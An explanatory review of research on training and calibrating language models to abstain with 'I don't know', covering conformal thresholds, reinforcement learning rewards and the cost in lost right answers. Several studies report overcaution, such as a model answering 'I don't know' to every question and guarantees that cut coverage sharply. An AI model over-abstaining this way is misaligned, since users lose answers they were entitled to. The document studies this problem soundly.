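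Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, measured the effect of a shift in question difficulty on multiple-choice school science questions. They set one threshold per model to keep the error rate among answered questions below 10%, then increased the share of hard questions from a third to a half. The error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B, 32% for a Llama model and 15% for a Gemma model, compared with 9% to 11% of trials without the shift. Qwen3-4B's average error rate was 9.9%, so many of the violations must have been small, but the shift was also mild.

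Setting separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions eliminated the violations for Qwen and Llama and reduced them to 11% for Gemma. Salem and colleagues also developed a version that guarantees the limit for all groups at once, but it reduced coverage from 84.9% to 47.8% for Qwen and from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama.

To set group thresholds, a developer must know the groups in advance and have labelled questions from each. When Salem and colleagues moved to a new source of questions, 25 labelled examples were too few to certify any threshold. A system that errs 10% of the time gets 25 questions in a row right about 7% of the time, so even a perfect score on 25 questions doesn't establish an error rate below 10% with 95% confidence. With 500 labelled examples, Llama could answer 70.4% of the new questions.

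Developers who have no labelled examples of the new questions can at least test their rule on other shifts. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied small language models that choose from a fixed list of options. They trained a score to predict errors on familiar data and two unfamiliar datasets, then certified a threshold for a 10% error limit. On other shifts, the error rate exceeded the limit in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, compared with 5 to 15 when they used the highest label probability as the score. They left distance from the training data out of the score because it predicted errors under some shifts but not others. They state that no guarantee is possible for shifts nobody has seen.

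*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) also adapts the calibration, giving more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones, but it produces sets of possible answers instead of abstentions. Exchangeability can fail even when the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) points out that changing the sampling temperature or numerical precision after calibration changes the scores, so the old threshold may no longer be valid.

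A deployed system could also keep adjusting its threshold. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) presents a method that learns from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each answer. It keeps a weight for each of 1,000 possible thresholds, draws one threshold for every question, and lowers the weights of those that lead to errors or abstentions. If a user rejects an answer with a score of 0.7, every threshold up to 0.7 would have let that answer through, so the method can adjust all of them at once. Over a long enough stream of questions, the error rate among answers approaches the limit or stays below it, even if the questions change or an adversary chooses them.

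This guarantee covers only the stream as a whole. With a limit of 10%, GPT-5.4 and a small Llama model got about 16% to 21% of their answers wrong on the harder of two question sets and 5% to 7% on the easier one. When hard questions made up 80% of the stream, the overall error rate was 11% to 14% after 60,000 questions. The feedback came from a language model that had the correct answers. Real users often can't recognise a silent failure, so they might approve a wrong answer, which would teach the system to be less cautious.

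### Training on "I don't know"

Early attempts to train abstention relied on relabelling. In R-Tuning, a method from 2024, developers ask a model questions with known answers, find the ones it gets wrong, and fine-tune it to express uncertainty on those. More recent work uses reinforcement learning.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tried both on small open models. They used multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams and added "I don't know" to the four options. A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned −1 and an abstention earned a fixed reward r. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining when p, the chance of being right, is above (1 + r)/2. The table gives percentages for models trained by reinforcement learning alone.

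| Reward r | Break-even p | Granite 2B right | Granite 2B wrong | Granite 2B abstained | Qwen3-4B right | Qwen3-4B wrong | Qwen3-4B abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 44.8 | 48.6 | 6.6 | 65.4 | 27.3 | 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25 | 49.1 | 50.8 | 0 | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 7 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 50 | 15 | 6 | 78 | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 65 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41 |

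At r = −0.5, a blind guess among four options has the same expected reward as abstaining, and neither model abstained. At r = 0.3, Qwen gave far fewer wrong answers, but Granite responded "I don't know" to every question. A model that is right less than half the time gets more reward by always abstaining than by always answering, and Granite's training never got past always abstaining.

At r = 0, Qwen gave as many wrong answers after training as before, and its share of right answers fell by about ten percentage points. The test had only around 100 questions, so this drop could be due to chance. Even so, the results don't support choosing a reward from the break-even formula alone, because the same reward had very different effects on the two models.

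### Why abstention rewards are hard to learn from

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model sometimes produces. Before training, Granite abstained only 0.03% of the time on open-ended maths problems, and after training with an abstention reward of −0.25 it never abstained. Jha and colleagues attribute this to insufficient exploration.

Terven and colleagues also point out that, under a common training method, the penalty for errors has no effect unless at least one of the sampled responses abstains. The method samples several responses to the same question, subtracts the average reward of the other responses from each reward, and makes responses with a positive result more likely. Suppose four responses all give an answer, one of them is right, and τ is 0.85. The rewards are 0.15 for the right answer and −0.85 for each wrong one, and after the subtraction they are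 1 and −0.33. With τ at 0.65, the rewards are 0.35 and −0.65, but the subtraction again gives 1 and −0.33.

Researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA twelve times, with three random seeds for each of four designs. The designs differed in how many responses they compared, how many thresholds they used for each question, and whether the reward depended on the threshold. None of these choices gave a consistent improvement. Average scores ranged from −0.027 to 0.009, while always abstaining scores 0. A separate selector, trained to judge the original model's answers, scored 0.042. The selector used more training questions, so the comparison isn't exact, but its three runs took under 2 hours in total, compared with almost 24 hours for the twelve reinforcement-learning runs.

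Training can also cause the opposite problem, a model that always abstains. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, using a maze where a small network could try to reach a goal or retreat to an easy-to-reach safe square. The network received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, c for reaching the safe square and 0 for an error. With one standard training method, it stopped using the safe square at c = 0.1, made limited progress at c = 0.2, and retreated every time at c = 0.3 or more.

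They trace this to the slope of the objective. If p_S, p_F and p_E are the probabilities of success, fallback (here, retreating) and error, ordinary training maximises

J = p_S + c · p_F

When a model almost always falls back, the slope of J is close to zero, so training hardly changes the model. The proposed replacement is

J = (1 − c) · log p_S + c · log(1 − p_E)

Suppose a model falls back 98% of the time, succeeds 1% of the time and errs 1% of the time, and c is 0.4. In a simple three-way softmax, the slope towards success is 0.006 for the ordinary objective and 0.59 for the logarithmic objective, which makes the logarithmic slope about a hundred times steeper.

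The logarithmic objective also changes how often the model should attempt hard problems. Suppose an attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p. When p is above c, both objectives are highest if the model always attempts the problem. When p is below c, the ordinary objective is highest if the model never attempts it, while the logarithmic one is highest if the model attempts it a fraction (1 − c)/(1 − p) of the time, or 40% of the time if c is 0.8 and p is 0.5. The model therefore keeps practising hard problems, but makes some errors that a strict threshold would have prevented.

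Arora and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths problems, using a separate instruction for each of five values of c. For c = 0.8, the prompt included "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." On AIME, a difficult maths competition for school students, the model answered 79.1% of problems wrongly under the boldest instruction and 8.9% under the most cautious, while the share of right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The method also produced more right answers at a lower error rate than training with calibration rewards and then applying a threshold.

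In the game Minesweeper, rewarding the fallback led the model to finish more boards and hit fewer mines. The model could finish the board, hit a mine, or run out of turns without hitting one, which counted as the fallback. With no reward for the fallback, it finished 67.4% of boards and hit a mine on 17.0%. With a reward of c = 0.5, it finished 77.4% and hit a mine on 6.0%. Arora and colleagues suggest that cautious moves led to safer positions, from which the model could finish more easily.

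### Right answers lost to caution

Any rule or training method that removes wrong answers may also remove some right ones. The table compares these effects in three studies that used versions of Qwen3-4B, giving right and wrong answers as percentages of all questions before and after the change. The AIME percentages are calculated as if the model always attempted an answer under the boldest instruction.

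| System | Right | Wrong | Right lost per wrong removed | Same, if abstaining at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues, AIME | 21 to 18 | 79 to 9 | 0.04 | 0.3 |
| Jha and colleagues, r = 0.3 | 65 to 48 | 27 to 10 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Salem and colleagues, one threshold | 87 to 79 | 13 to 6 | 1.3 | 6.9 |
| Salem and colleagues, guarantee for all groups | 87 to 47 | 13 to 1 | 3.5 | 6.9 |

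All four systems did better than random abstention, but the number of right answers they lost for each wrong answer avoided differs by a factor of about 80. Much of this difference comes from how hard the questions were for each model. A model that is right 87% of the time loses many right answers as soon as it abstains more strictly, whereas a model that gets four out of five problems wrong has few to lose. The guarantee for all groups is worth having only if a wrong answer does at least 3.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

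Simple instructions can cause over-abstention too. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) combined an instruction to abstain with a threshold on three signals: agreement between samples, stability under rephrasing and overlap with the supplied text. In a test of 50 questions, the instruction alone led GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to decline one of the ten answerable questions, and adding the threshold did not improve their results. The threshold alone allowed answers to all ten, but also to seven of the ten questions whose sources contradicted each other. A second test of 100 questions can't reveal over-abstention because it counted every answer as an error.

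One reply is that users can choose how much caution they want. Arora and colleagues trained a model that changes its behaviour with the instruction, so it can guess freely for someone collecting ideas and abstain more for someone who can't check the answers. Instead of refusing, the system could also pass the question to a stronger model or to a person.

### The phrase without the judgement

Training can make a model output "I don't know" more often without improving its choice of when to abstain. If it abstains on the questions it is more likely to get wrong, its accuracy on the rest should rise.

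By this test, relabelling did badly in Jha and colleagues' experiments. In one version, they replaced the answers to a random 30% of the training questions with "I don't know" before reinforcement learning. Granite then abstained on 21% of the medical questions, but it was right on 49% of those it answered, compared with 48% before training. In the R-Tuning version, which relabelled only the questions Granite had got wrong, it was right on 51% of those it answered. On maths problems, 39% of its answers were right in the R-Tuning version, compared with 57% with random relabelling.

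Jha and colleagues think that choosing the right questions to relabel, surprisingly, did harm because the R-Tuning model abstained about 60% of the time after fine-tuning, twice as often as the other model, and reinforcement learning couldn't undo this. They suggest limiting abstentions to 20–30% of the fine-tuning data. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the choice of questions from that of the number of abstentions, so it doesn't refute Kang and colleagues' finding that the labels have to match what the model doesn't know.

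Terven and colleagues found that their trained models barely responded to the threshold in the prompt. Raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced coverage by 2.0 percentage points when the training reward had depended on the threshold and by 2.2 points when it had not. The same change reduced the selector's coverage from about 41% to 21%. The models had apparently learned a general level of caution instead of how to apply a particular threshold.

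The maths results of Arora and colleagues are the best evidence that training can teach judgement. On AIME, accuracy among the answers given rose from about 21% to about 67% under the most cautious instruction, which still left a third of those answers wrong. The model's written reasoning also included explanations for abstaining, such as having found a mistake or being unable to recall a technique. Those explanations are weaker evidence than the accuracy, because a model could learn to write them without using them to decide.

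### New kinds of question

Terven and colleagues fitted their selector and the simpler P(True) filter on TriviaQA, and both scored lower on NQ-Open than always abstaining. For each threshold, the table gives the percentage of questions answered and the percentage of those answers that were wrong.

| Questions | Threshold | Filter, answered | Filter, wrong | Selector, answered | Selector, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
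| TriviaQA | 0.65 | 40.2 | 23.0 | 40.9 | 16.2 |
| TriviaQA | 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 20.9 | 11.3 |
| NQ-Open | 0.65 | 21.2 | 63.2 | 14.7 | 45.7 |
| NQ-Open | 0.85 | 0.2 | 100.0 | 4.3 | 33.8 |

A threshold of 0.85 should keep errors below 15% of the answers given. The selector achieved this on TriviaQA, but a third of its answers on NQ-Open were wrong. It still ranked answers fairly well on NQ-Open, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.85 on TriviaQA. Most of the failure therefore came from miscalibrated probabilities, which new labelled examples could correct.

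Part of the error rate comes from mistakes in the automatic grading. Terven and colleagues reviewed 62 responses that the grader had marked wrong across the two datasets and judged 40 of them right. Correcting only the reviewed responses raised the selector's average score on NQ-Open from −0.012 to −0.004, which is too close to zero to tell whether the selector did better or worse than always abstaining.

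Arora and colleagues report better transfer for their model, which they trained only on maths. They tested it on AbstentionBench, which covers many other subjects. Its average F1 score rose from 0.472 under a bold instruction to 0.677 under the most cautious one, while an ordinary Qwen3 chat model of the same size scored 0.590. F1 combines the share of abstentions that are correct with the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. But a model can get a high F1 score by abstaining indiscriminately. If half the questions in a test are unanswerable, a model that abstains on every question scores 0.667.
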